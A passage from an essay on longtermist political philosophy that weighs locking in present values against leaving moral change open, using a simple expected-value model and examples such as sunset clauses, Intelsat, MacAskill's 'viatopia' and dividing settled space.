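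Real people disagree along similar lines. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, distinguishes "humanity forever" views from views like Faggella's. To someone with a "humanity forever" view, a future without recognisably human values might seem empty, even if its inhabitants reflected a great deal and did nothing we would find offensive. People who share Faggella's view think a great future must be radically different from humanity today. Moorhouse expects both sides to want to prevent an obvious disaster with AI, but perhaps to disagree profoundly about what should come next.

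### What the numbers leave out

The model scores outcomes without regard to how people bring them about, so a lock-in worth 60 gets the same score whether everybody agreed to it or an army imposed it. This leaves out Lewis's charge of tyranny. MacAskill notes that *Better Futures* doesn't discuss whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process. Schliesser presses that question. He points out that most of MacAskill's examples of lasting lock-in came from conquest, and objects that nobody has authorised MacAskill's movement to legislate for humanity. A person might think staying open is a bad bet and still refuse to lock in values, because she has no right to decide for everyone else.

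The formula also represents the decision as one person's. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. But parliaments and treaty organisations include people like each of the three evaluators, who would have to agree on a policy while still disagreeing about whose numbers were correct.

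Another assumption is that anyone who tries to lock in good values will succeed. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the wrong people take over the machinery and create a worthless future. The expected value of the attempt then falls from 60 to 45, and p only has to exceed 1/12 for the first evaluator to stay open. This danger is realistic. MacAskill thinks people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic.

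Finally, schools, courts and a free press may raise p by making it more likely that values change for good reasons. Someone who finds that p is just below her threshold might do better to raise p than to lock in any values.

### Between fixed and open

Many policies would fix something for a while, or fix some things and leave others open. Suppose the first evaluator thinks p is only 1/4. Staying open is then worth 55 to her, so she prefers locking in, which is worth 60. But if she could wait and lock in present values only when she saw drift begin, the expected value would be ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 60 = 70. This assumes that somebody would notice the drift in time and still hold the old values firmly enough to act. Hanson's examples of drift suggest that people rarely would.

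Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay in the series, recommends commitments that expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. A modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

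Expiry dates work less well against rulers who intend to stay in power. A government that controls the army and the news can probably win a vote to renew its powers, which is how a lock-in might become too entrenched to reverse. Expiry dates also threaten good rules. Few people would want the ban on slavery to lapse every nineteen years unless a majority renewed it. It seems sensible to put time limits on new powers but not on basic protections, though people would still disagree about which rules belong in each category.

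A society could also lock in how it makes decisions while leaving the decisions themselves open. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people approve of, such as voting and moral reflection. MacAskill's "viatopia" has a similar aim. It is a state in which society can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever those turn out to be. He thinks it would probably have little existential risk, many flourishing moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. It would not be neutral, because someone who believed that God had already revealed the one right way to live would think it a mistake to keep debating the good life forever.

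Persson and Savulescu fear that a society that locks in tolerance will give intolerant movements room to grow and eventually win. A fixed procedure can partly address this fear, because a society can let people argue against elections without letting them cancel one. But someone has to enforce that limit, and Hanson's worry about central powers applies to the enforcers.

The third evaluator cares about human nature but not about preserving every present opinion, so he has a middle option of his own. He could ban deep alterations to people and leave all other moral questions open, which is the top-right cell of the earlier table of nature and values. Suppose he values guided change among unaltered humans at 80 and still values drift among them at 0. He should then prefer the limited ban to a full lock-in if p is above 3/4.

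Different groups could also make different choices about whether to stay human. Moorhouse thinks that trade and compromise may be possible between people who want humanity to last for ever and people who want worthy successors. Someone who wants humanity to last might be content if her own part of the universe stayed human and nobody did anything repugnant elsewhere. If defence is much easier than attack in space, such a division could last a very long time. The first allocation would then matter enormously, and letting groups keep whatever they reached first would favour whoever had the best rockets at the start.

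MacAskill therefore suggests delaying the settlement of space until people have agreed on how to share it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* replies that space treaties written now might be worse than ones a superintelligent AI would later help us write. That is a better reason to give the treaties an expiry date than to have no treaties, since taking back a settled star system may be much harder than rewriting a treaty.

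Even a fair division would bind people who had no part in making it. A child born in the human region might want a kind of mind that its laws forbid, and a child of the successors might want to grow old and die. Both would need the freedom to leave and enough knowledge of the other region to decide whether they wanted to.
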